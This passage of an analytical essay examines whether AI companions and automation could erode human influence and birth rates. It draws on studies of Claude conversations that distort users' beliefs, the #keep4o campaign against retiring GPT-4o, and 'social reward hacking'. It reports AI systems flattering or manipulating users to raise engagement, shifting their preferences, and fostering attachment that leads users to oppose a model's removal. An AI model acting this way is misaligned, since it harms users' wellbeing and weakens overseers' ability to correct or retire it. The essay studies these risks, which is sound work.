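AI is developing much faster than any of these demographic changes would happen. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Others expect this to take longer. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century.

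Even 2050 is less than one generation away, so almost all of that year's voters, workers and officials have already been born. In the most extreme case in the table of companion effects, births fall by 40 per cent. If the whole effect began tomorrow, with the current total of about 135 million births a year, roughly 1.3 billion fewer children and young adults would be alive in 2050. Schools would have far fewer pupils, but the number of people older than 24 would be unaffected.

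If people lose influence to AI on either of these timetables, a shortage of people will not be the main reason. Companions could still affect influence sooner by changing how people already alive behave, for example by making users reluctant to switch AI systems off. Population decline would matter for influence mainly if companions became good enough to replace partners while AI in general remained unable to replace workers and experts for another century. That seems unlikely, since the same advances make AI better at both.

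Birth rates matter more for how many people there will be in the centuries after advanced AI arrives. Geruso and Spears warned in 2023 that depopulation could outpace technological progress, because a smaller world would have fewer scientists and engineers to make discoveries. AI that does research itself weakens that argument, but it would not give anyone a reason to have children. In a rich and peaceful world with a TFR of 1.2, births would still fall by about 43 per cent each generation. Whether that would be a loss depends partly on the moral value of people who might never exist.

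Forecasts for 2300 are also much less reliable if AI changes how people live within decades. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick end their forecast by acknowledging that AI could change all of it. A slow decline would leave time to respond. At a TFR of 1.6, births would still be three-quarters of their present level after 30 years. But people could use that time only if they still controlled the institutions that would have to act.

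## How could people lose influence without being forced?

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions working for them partly through explicit control, such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions need people. A government that lets its people starve soon has nobody to farm, pay taxes or serve in the army, so even a dictator has to keep most of them alive. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than votes do, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

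If AI systems do the work, the second support disappears and the first weakens. A strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott achieves little if the people taking part have no wages to spend.

### The economy and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for work. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of the output. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms pay less in wages and people have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what people want. A firm that preferred to keep its human managers would have to compete with firms that decided faster without them.

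The early stages could look like good news. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Suppose that people start out with all the income in an economy. If their income triples while the economy grows a hundredfold, they are richer but direct only 3 per cent of spending, which is relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need. If demand from AI companies had also raised land and energy prices tenfold, the same people could afford only 30 per cent as much land or energy as before.

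The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh rule gently. A government that gave these jobs to AI systems would have less to fear from its citizens. Elections might continue, but ministers could come to depend on AI systems for drafting laws and even for knowing what the existing law is.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one only moves the problem. For example, the state could tax AI profits and share them out, but people who live on state payments no longer have leverage over the government as taxpayers, while the government gains leverage over them. Companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the new laws favour automation, the companies grow richer and can spend more on the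 next campaign, so people can lose influence without anyone planning it.

### Did states treat citizens well because they needed them?

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, made a historical version of the argument in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He believes Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to produce growth.

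One of his examples is Prussia, which began to educate its population in the 1700s. He draws on the researcher Allan Dafoe's account, in which large armies with muskets were becoming more effective than knights and badly armed peasants, and the soldiers needed some education to use them. The elites disliked educating the population but had to keep up with rival states. If robots fight better than people, the same pressure could work in reverse.

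Being needed has not always made people free, however. Slave owners needed the labour of the people they enslaved but gave them no rights. Duvenaud's argument better explains why even terrible governments keep most of their people alive. Freedom also required free people to be more productive than unfree ones, and AI could remove that advantage too.

Oil-rich countries partly show how a state might treat citizens whose taxes it doesn't need. In Saudi Arabia, according to Duvenaud, well-connected families hold comfortable jobs that they may lose if they make trouble. Norway has a strong democratic government and has shared its oil wealth widely, so such a state can still serve its citizens. But both countries still need people to teach children and staff an army, and a state with advanced AI might not.

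### Ideas that can survive without people

An economy run by AI could reduce people's influence even if they were happily married and had never used a chatbot. Companions also bring AI into private life, where people form many of their opinions and find their allies.

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as something that evolves. A recipe or a religion survives if people pass it on. Harmful ideas can spread too, but their spread has always been limited, because an idea that ruins the communities that hold it loses the people who would pass it on. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. But a crusade and the Inquisition destroyed the Cathars by force, so they are a poor example of an idea dying out from its own effects.

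A way of life in which few people have children loses members over time unless it keeps attracting new ones from outside. AI systems could remove this limit by passing the way of life on themselves, so that it could outlast its members. The children of people who wanted large families might learn it from their AI companions, which would weaken the selection for wanting large families that could otherwise bring birth rates back up.

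A character called Sydney has already spread in roughly this way. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on this persona, which was moody and at times hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and companies trained later models on data that included these texts. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, but models can now reproduce a character that their makers did not design.

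In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and that AI could remove this constraint. But he objects that people who still have money will be the main customers for culture, so culture will continue to suit them. Duvenaud accepts that AI systems might always make some culture for people, but he expects it to be a small niche compared with what they produce for one another. He also fears that it would survive only as long as people's property rights did.

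### What users believe and want

A companion could also reduce people's influence by changing their minds. If a chatbot talks someone into wanting something and he votes for it, he still has a vote, but he has less control over what it achieves.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Duvenaud is another of the authors. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that one or more of these is true:

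- The person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
- The person's value judgements do not reflect their own values.
- The person's actions conflict with their values.

For example, an AI could disempower someone who is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. It could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring about it less than she really does, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless it affects a person's beliefs, values or ability to act on them. A person who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where she wants to go, so the people Hendrycks describes as lost without Google Maps would not count as disempowered.

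Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an AI confirming a delusion. They separately counted conversations with signs that disempowerment had happened.

| What the conversations contained | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
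| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | None found |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Conversations about personal subjects were much riskier than those about technical ones. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

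Users usually invited Claude's influence. They asked whether a partner was manipulating them, or what to text back, and Claude gave a confident verdict or a complete script. Some who sent Claude's messages regretted doing so and said things like "it wasn't me".

The more attached users were to Claude, the more often their conversations had the potential to disempower them. Among conversations where that potential was at least moderate, attachment was also one of the factors most strongly linked to signs of actual disempowerment. In severe cases of attachment, users treated Claude as a husband or girlfriend, with a name and an anniversary. These findings are correlations, so attachment may not be the cause. For example, a failing marriage may lead someone both to cling to an AI and to take bad advice from it.

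In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were wrong. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, since many already regretted it. A company that trained its AI on quick ratings could therefore encourage disempowerment without meaning to. Anthropic's own preference model, which scores answers during training, did little to encourage or discourage it in a test on 360 artificial prompts.

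The exact rates are uncertain because Claude also classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" case that Claude rated "severe" would still count as within one level. Because these events are so rare, one false alarm in every 2,000 conversations would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. But people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to tell it, so the count of actual harm is probably too low.

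Researchers also can't tell from transcripts whether affection itself makes people easier to persuade. To find out, they would have to assign people at random to a warm or a cold version of the same AI, let them get to know it for several weeks, and then have both versions argue for the same policy. Kirk and colleagues showed that an AI's warmth can be adjusted. If the cold version persuaded people just as well, the danger would come from AI's skill at arguing, and companions would be no more dangerous than other chatbots.

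Whoever controls an AI companion could influence how its users see contested subjects. Duvenaud points out that people used to fight over how Wikipedia described such subjects, and that influencing how ChatGPT describes them is now more valuable. Anyone can read a biased Wikipedia article and complain about it, but a companion's bias would be harder to notice because each user has a different conversation in private.

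### Would people with fewer friends still organise?

People who have little power alone often get their way by acting together, and many join a protest or a union because a friend asks them to. Suppose every striker has ten friends and persuades one in eight of them to join. The first 100 strikers bring in 125 more, who bring in another 156, and the strike keeps growing. If AI companions had replaced three of each person's friends, the first 100 would bring in only 88, who would bring in 77, and the strike would eventually run out of recruits.

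The numbers are invented, and friendships do not seem to have declined nearly this much. Zhang and colleagues, and separately Fang and colleagues, found only weak links between chatbot use and time spent with other people, and neither could show that chatbots were the cause.

Most protests get their power from disruption rather than friendship. Duvenaud recalls the Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine rule during the pandemic by driving to the capital and honking for weeks. Their trucks gave them leverage. If AI systems drive the trucks, protesters will need another way to cause disruption, even if they have many friends. Duvenaud expects people without jobs to become almost full-time activists, which could tempt governments to restrict protest.

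Personal ties also help people find out who is in charge. If a general announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can phone soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. If robots replaced the soldiers, people would lose this way of checking.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

Hendrycks predicted that people who depended emotionally on AI would resist switching it off. OpenAI unintentionally tested this prediction in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Protests began within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

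Not everyone was grieving. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Attachment appeared in about two-thirds of the 611 posts that fitted at least one of the study's categories. Lai also found that users who felt OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to protest in the language of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's other users.

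The campaign continued after the first dispute. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, many of them about how OpenAI ought to manage its models. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o after all, the petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked it to open-source the model. Some users built their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

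OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February anyway. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That figure understates its popularity among people who could choose it, since the company had restored it only for paying users. OpenAI also said it had given later models more warmth and personality because of the earlier complaints.

Hendrycks was therefore right that attached users would resist, but they delayed GPT-4o's retirement by only six months. The delay did little harm because OpenAI wanted to remove the model for convenience. Six months could be far too long if a model turned out to be dangerous, although the company would then have a stronger reason to ignore the protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead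 them to oppose its removal.

The users criticised the company instead of defending it. The #keep4o movement's press release (2026) accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". A member of OpenAI's staff had written of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon." Users might side with a company if a government tried to ban their companion, but these protests aren't evidence either way. They do show that people attached to an AI can still organise, at least on its behalf.

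Duvenaud sees the episode as an early example of people demanding resources for an AI that its maker had meant to drop. He does not consider the episode itself disempowerment, because the users wanted more GPT-4o and got it. He worries about later campaigns in which people might argue that AI systems deserve rights or resources more than other people do.

### Would people keep their property and their votes?

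The simplest objection is that people will own the AI systems. If machines do all the work and people receive all the profits, people will be richer than ever. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, adds that governments can tax those profits and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI.

Duvenaud replies with the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He said in 2025 that many people today could miss out in the same way, because ordinary investors could not then buy shares in companies like Anthropic. The example is fairly reassuring about survival, though, because few aristocrats starved when they lost their dominance.

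Votes may be less reliable than shares. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep their voting rights while real power moved elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, its people get less practice at making judgements, until nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions. The British monarchy lost power in a similar way, keeping the crown while Parliament gradually took over the decisions.

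Another objection is that AI advisers truly on people's side would warn them in time. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that warnings are enough. Many people could see the First World War coming, and their efforts to prepare for it helped to bring it about. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have fully loyal advisers, since such advisers would help them organise effective protests.

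Rich societies already support many people who do no paid work, including children and pensioners, which is good evidence that people do not have to be useful to be treated well. But these groups depend on workers who love them or who expect to be old themselves. If nobody worked, every group would depend on the same public fund. Duvenaud fears that politics would then become a permanent fight in which each group could gain only at another's expense.

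Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to make a democracy take away its citizens' freedoms. Duvenaud agreed that governments could avoid the worst outcomes by coordinating early. His argument is therefore a warning about incentives, and we can't use it to predict how strongly governments would resist them.

### Would people fight back?

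In the most detailed critique from 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Every feedback loop in their account makes things worse. History suggests that people would resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ.

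He thinks that companions could divide people. Some users would grow attached and join a camp of "AI-loyalists", along with people whose jobs depended on the industry. Others would feel that AI was controlling them and react against it, as people often do when something threatens their freedom. This could lead to open conflict instead of a quiet decline.

Jedlička is right that a forecast without opposition is incomplete, but his examples of people resisting don't show that resistance will succeed. The loom-breakers did not stop the looms, and Jedlička notes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need people. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it spreads.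 Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted them.

### Could people lose influence while their numbers held steady?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats loss of influence as an outcome distinct from extinction. People might remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say in the direction of civilisation. For that to happen, they would have to hand decisions to AI and also lose every realistic way of taking those decisions back. By that standard, a country that lets AI run its power grid has kept its influence if it can still change the AI's goals or replace it.

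People could lose influence without any fall in population. A firm that no longer needs workers has no more use for 50 million people's labor than for 5 million's, and a government with an automated army has little to fear from a population of either size. Births could even recover while people's influence continued to fall. The pressure would come more from AI that could replace workers, soldiers and officials than from companions, which would not be essential but might make people less willing to resist.

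A loss of influence could later reduce human numbers. If everyone lived on a basic income paid for by AI, each new child would add to the cost without adding to production. Wiblin suggested that such a system would probably need limits on reproduction, and Duvenaud agreed. People who had given up their influence without being forced might then have someone else decide how many children they could have.

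## If everyone chose it, is it an alignment failure?

In a hypothetical country, every AI companion does what its user asks. The users are content, nobody has deceived them, and they can cancel whenever they like. Many of them never start a family, and each generation is half the size of the one before. If alignment concerns only whether each AI system does what its user wants, every one of these companions is aligned.

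A decline that people chose could still be an alignment failure in the broader sense that Kulveit and colleagues use, which applies to whole societies, but only if people in some way did not want it. They might have chosen without thinking it through, or the companions might have changed what people wanted. Their separate choices might have added up to a result few of them wanted. Or the companions might have imitated something people need without providing it.

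Earlier changes in family life are a useful check on these arguments. Contraception let couples have fewer children, education gave women alternatives to early marriage, and novels gave readers imaginary company and new ideas about love. Few people regard any of these as a failure, so an argument that applies equally to them is probably unsound.

### Yudkowsky's failed utopia

In *Failed Utopia #4-2*, a January 2009 short story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a powerful AI concludes that men and women would be happier apart. It moves the men to Mars and the women to Venus, improves their health and gives each person an artificial partner made to suit them. The main character, Stephen Grass, is horrified and has been separated from his wife. The AI's programmer had built in 107 precautions, one of which applies once 90 per cent of humanity has asked for the AI's death, and the share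 who have asked soon reaches 89.8 per cent.

The story is a poor model of voluntary substitution because the AI separates people without asking them, and they know at once that they don't want what it has done. If the AI instead held its poll ten years later, when most people had fallen in love with their new partners and would vote to keep it running, it would be much harder to say whether the AI had failed.

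Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), published a day before the story, is closer to the voluntary case. It describes a future in which men and women retreat to artificial lovers without feelings, until the sexes have nothing more to do with each other. Yudkowsky accepts that many couples are badly matched, but would rather make small changes to people's behaviour or desires than give everyone an artificial lover.

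His main objection is that love may be the most complicated thing people do, because it involves another mind as complex as their own. If people got the same pleasure from something designed to please them, human life would become simpler, which he considers a serious loss. One commenter replied that a well-designed artificial lover need not be simple, since a chess champion might find a computer a more interesting opponent than any human, even though the computer feels nothing.

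Yudkowsky's objection is about what makes a life valuable, and someone who prefers a simple, contented life could reject it without making a mistake. He concedes at the end of the essay that he can't show his wish for humanity to stay together should bind people who don't share it. To call the outcome an alignment failure, we would need a reason to think it conflicts with what the people themselves want.

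### Would people choose it after careful thought?

One possible reason is the difference between what people choose in the moment and their reflective preferences, meaning what they would want after informed and unhurried thought:

1. A choice shows what someone really wants only if they would still make it after informed and unhurried thought.
2. After such thought, many people who settle for an AI companion would want a human partner or a child.
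3. Their choices therefore don't show that they want a life without either.

People do sometimes change their minds in this way. A friend once told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with artificial "catgirls". When Yudkowsky said he would get bored, the friend answered that he would alter his brain to prevent that. Two years later the friend no longer wanted any of it.

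Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe a blogger who unintentionally fell in love with a chatbot after hours of uninterrupted conversation. The blogger enjoyed its company more than that of 99 per cent of people, but compared the experience to being hacked.

This argument does not count against contraception, which usually helps people act on their considered plans. Unplanned births can also conflict with what people would want on reflection. In a 14-country survey for *The real fertility crisis* (2025), a report by UNFPA, the UN's reproductive health agency, 32 per cent of adults said that they or a partner had had an unintended pregnancy. The argument also doesn't count against education, which gives women more information and more options to think about. Nor does it count against novels, since few readers regret them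 altogether, even if they might regret staying up all night with one.

The argument also doesn't count against every AI companion. A widow might think carefully about marrying again and decide that she would rather talk to a chatbot. If most users would decide the same after careful thought, their choices would reflect what they want, however few children they had.

It is hard to know what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky told his friend "No, you don't", and turned out to be right, but people have said much the same to women who don't want children. Anyone who dislikes a choice can claim that the person would reject it on reflection. The argument needs evidence from users, such as regret that lasts after they stop using a companion.

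### What if the companion changed what people want?

Regret would be a poor guide if companions also changed what people wanted, because a user who no longer cares about having a family won't regret not having one. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Satisfying a preference counts in a companion's favour only if the companion did not create that preference by means the user would object to.
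2. Companions can weaken people's wish for human relationships by such means.
3. A user's contentment is therefore not enough to show that the companion has served them well.

Developers usually align an AI system by giving it a goal based on what people want, then using people's feedback to correct it. This works best if what people want doesn't change as they use the system. But a companion that someone talks to every day can change both what they want and how they judge its answers. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues address this problem with "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other.

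Suppose a lonely man asks a companion to help him make friends, and at first he rates it 5 out of 10. His rating could rise to 9 because the companion helps him find friends, or because it is such good company that he stops wanting any. The companion's developer would see the same improvement either way, but the man would get what he asked for only in the first case.

Kirk and colleagues call the harmful version "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI scores well in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues such as flattery to change what users want or believe, which improves a short-term measure such as conversation length but harms users' long-term wellbeing. It may be most worrying when neither the company nor the user intends it, because nobody is looking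 for it.

Some evidence supports parts of this process. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users tended to like conversations that could distort their beliefs. In the four-week trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, friendlier chatbots made people keener on AI companionship, but the trial did not show that they wanted human company any less.

Education and fiction also change what people want. Schooling may lead a girl to want a career and two children instead of six, and Brazil's soap operas seem to have made small families more attractive. If outside influence alone made a preference suspect, schools and soap operas would be as objectionable as AI companions. The argument therefore depends on the words "by means the user would object to".

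Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate influence is hard to distinguish from undue influence. A reasonable test is whether people would still accept the influence once they understood it. A woman who realises that school made her want a smaller family probably won't feel cheated, but a man might well feel cheated if he learned that his companion had discouraged him from going out because longer conversations improved its score. A novelist is also less able than a companion to exploit a particular reader, because the novelist can't rewrite the next chapter whenever that reader puts the book down.

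Some users know that the company wants to keep them talking, but they like the result anyway. For them, this argument gives no reason to think anything has gone wrong.

### What if few people wanted the overall result?

People can also end up with something they don't want even though nobody has manipulated them and each of them chose sensibly:

1. Each person has good reason to spend more time with an AI companion, whatever everyone else does.
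2. Each person who does so makes human company a little scarcer or duller for others.
3. Most of these people would prefer that everyone held back.
4. Together they therefore produce a result that most of them don't want.

Suppose each of 100 villagers can spend a few evenings a week with a companion instead of going out. Each person who does so gains 3 points of satisfaction but makes village life slightly duller for the other 99, who lose 0.05 points each. If everyone does it, each person gains 3 points and loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, so they all end up 1.95 points worse off. Nobody can fix this alone, because a villager who gives up the companion loses the 3 points and still loses 4.95 from the others' choices.

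*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) describes a real example among American college students. On average, TikTok users wanted about $59 to give up their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give up the app. AI companions may be less of a trap, since someone without one does not miss out on what friends are posting. They could still become one if they left fewer people to meet.

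The fact that a choice harms other people is not enough to show that most people would prefer nobody to have it. For example, George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz argued in 1996 that the pill and legal abortion made American men feel less obliged to marry a pregnant girlfriend, so women who did not want to use either could be left worse off. It does not follow that most women would have preferred nobody to have the pill. Women's education likewise made it harder for men to find young wives, but few of the women who went to school would want to reverse it.

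The argument therefore depends on the claim that most companion users would prefer everyone to use companions less. Researchers could test this with the questions that Bursztyn and colleagues asked about TikTok, but none of the companion studies reviewed here has asked them. The argument is more convincing for dating and friendship than for world population. Many people care whether they can find a partner or whether the local school stays open, but far fewer have any view on how many humans there should be in 2300.

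### Do companions only imitate what people need?

In the 1940s and 1950s the biologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to ask for food. The chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. An artificial object like this, which triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing it imitates, is called a supernormal stimulus. AI companions may have a similar effect on people:

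1. People evolved to enjoy affection and attention because these were signs of having allies, a mate and help in hard times.
2. AI companions can give stronger signs of affection than people do, without providing the things that those signs used to indicate.
3. People need those things as well as the signs of them.
4. A contented user may therefore still have an unmet need.

Kirk and colleagues quote the head of Replika, who asked how anyone could fail to love something "that is always there for you, that never criticises you". A commenter on *Interpersonal Entanglement* had earlier imagined a stimulus so good that almost everyone would choose it.

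This argument fails if it defines a need as whatever an evolved pleasure helped our ancestors achieve. Sex is pleasant partly because it led to children, and contraception deliberately separates the two. Novels make readers grieve for people who never existed. Neither has failed anyone just because it allows a feeling without its original biological result. People have no duty to spread their genes just because evolution favoured genes that spread.

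The argument is stronger if it rests on needs that matter to the person. Earp and colleagues identify care, transaction, hierarchy and mating as four functions that relationships can serve. An AI girlfriend can offer kind words, which are part of care, but she can't drive her user to hospital or have a child with him. Kirk and colleagues use a psychological theory in which people need competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging), and they accept that companions may partly meet the last of these. Researchers can then study whether users go without help or belonging, as some may get both from friends and family.

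A companion might also leave people without something they value, in a way that no survey of wellbeing would detect. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank would feel exactly as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. If so, a life can feel perfect and still lack something important.

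Later experiments suggest that people refuse partly because they prefer the life they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had always been in such a machine. When told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When told they were really prisoners, 87 per cent stayed, and even when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half did. In a later study by Dan Weijers, people choosing for a stranger who was already used to both lives also split fairly evenly.

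The same bias could affect opinions about companions. Someone who has never had an AI partner may reject one because it is unfamiliar, and a long-term user may stay with theirs because it is familiar. Neither reaction reliably shows what they would want on reflection.

Companions also differ from Nozick's machine in that users usually know what they are talking to. A man in the tank believes he has made a friend, but Yurina Noguchi knew that Klaus was an AI when she exchanged vows with him. If she values the conversation and doesn't mind that nobody is there, Nozick's thought experiment gives no reason to think she is missing something she wants. For a user who does mind, the objection is that his choice conflicts with his own values, which is a claim about reflective preferences.

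### How many children do people want?

People's stated wishes about family size are the best available evidence on whether they endorse having so few children. UNFPA and the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults online in countries ranging from South Korea to Nigeria. Younger adults said how many children they expected to have compared with their ideal number, and people aged 50 and over said how many they had had.

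| Compared with their ideal number of children | Adults of reproductive age (expected) | Aged 50 and over (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 11% | 31% |
| The same | 37% | 38% |
| More | 7% | 12% |
| Did not know or would not say | 45% | 19% |

Nearly a third of the older group had fewer children than they would have liked. UNFPA (2025) was less precise in its press release, saying that 40 per cent of people over 50 "failed to have the number of children they wanted". Readers could easily take this to mean too few children, but the report's figures show that many of these people had more than their ideal.

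The shortfall may also be smaller than it sounds. If everyone who missed their ideal missed it by one child, giving them all their ideal number would add 0.19 children per person (0.31 − 0.12). That would raise a birth rate of 1.6 children per woman to about 1.8, still below replacement. The effect would be larger if people typically fell two children short.

The Centre for Social Justice, a British think tank, makes the stronger claim in *Heartbreak for 600,000 women who will "miss out" on motherhood, says report* (2026) that the United Kingdom would have no "birth gap" if women consistently had as many children as they hoped for. But hopes can change as people learn what else they want from life.

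Some critics think unintended births are still a bigger problem than births that people want but don't have. Writing for the advocacy group Population Connection, Nater (*The "real fertility crisis"?*, 2025) points out that the most common ideal in the survey was two children, while the world's birth rate is about 2.2 children per woman.

But the average differs from the most common answer. About 15 per cent of people wanted three children, and 10 or 11 per cent wanted four or more. Among those who gave a number, the average ideal is between 2.1 and 2.3, depending on how many children the last group wanted. So the total number of births worldwide may be close to what people want, while many individuals have more or fewer children than they want. In South Korea, about four in ten people wanted two children, but the birth rate in 2025 was 0.80 children per woman.

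Most younger people still say they want families. UNFPA's *Lives, Choices and Futures* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries. More than two-thirds wanted to marry or live with a partner. Among childless people in their late thirties, 79 per cent of men and 72 per cent of women hoped to have children, according to UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026). The survey was not nationally representative, so these percentages may not hold for these age groups as a whole.

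The number of children someone considers ideal can differ from the number they would choose on reflection. Someone who wants two children, a demanding career and a home in central London may decide after careful thought to have one child, and may fully endorse that choice. In the 2025 survey, 13 per cent of those who had or wanted children named a change of heart as a reason they had had, or might have, fewer than they first wanted, while 39 per cent named a lack of money.

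Some people also seem to allow for their circumstances when they state their ideal number of children. When asked what might lead them to have more children than their ideal, 21 per cent chose better economic conditions. One of several possible explanations UNFPA offers is that people become open to another child once they can afford it, which would mean their stated ideal partly reflected what they thought was realistic.

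The surveys suggest that many people have not endorsed the small families they already have. They don't show whether people would endorse having fewer children because of AI companions, since the published findings don't cover companions. The gap between wanted and actual births could even be misleading. If companions persuaded people who now want two children to want none, that gap would shrink as births fell. Researchers would need to know what people wanted before they used a companion.

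### The case for accepting people's choices

Nobody owes another person a date, a marriage or a child. Freedom of association includes the freedom to keep to oneself, and a society that lets people live alone with their books needs a reason to stop them from living alone with a chatbot. A duty to keep up the population would also fall mainly on women, who would have to bear the children.

Liberty is a strong reason not to force people into families, but it doesn't settle whether something has gone wrong. The people of a town may be right to regret losing their choir, even though they shouldn't make anyone sing. People could likewise see a shrinking population as a collective failure and still oppose forcing anyone to have children.

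The benefits to people who would otherwise be alone also count against calling companions a failure. In the 2025 survey, 14 per cent of those who had or wanted children, and 25 per cent in Thailand, gave the lack of a suitable partner as a reason for having fewer than they wanted. In the 2026 survey, about a quarter of those aged 25 to 39 wanted a partner but were single and not dating. One UNFPA page gives this as a share of everyone that age, but UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026) gives it as a share of those who want a partner.

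An AI companion could make life better for many of these people without preventing any relationship. Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that the support some users feel they get from companions can help prevent suicide. Helping someone through such a crisis does a great deal of good, whatever happens to the birth rate. But people who want a partner also have the most to lose if a companion leads them to stop looking.

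### Are people who are never born worse off?

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when a happy life never begins. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing overall, so an extra happy life makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and a person who never exists isn't worse off than they would have been. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the person-affecting view in 1973 by saying that we favour making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people.

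Suppose the world could have either 8 billion people with 60 points of wellbeing each, or 4 billion of the same people with 90 points each. The smaller population totals 360 billion points instead of 480 billion, so it is worse on the total view. It is better on the person-affecting view, because everyone who exists in it gains 30 points and the 4 billion who were never born lose nothing.

If the smaller population lived alongside 5 billion AI systems, each with 50 points of wellbeing of its own, the total would rise to 610 billion. The total view would then favour fewer people and more AI. The verdict on a voluntary decline depends on both the theory and the facts:

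| What the decline is like | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
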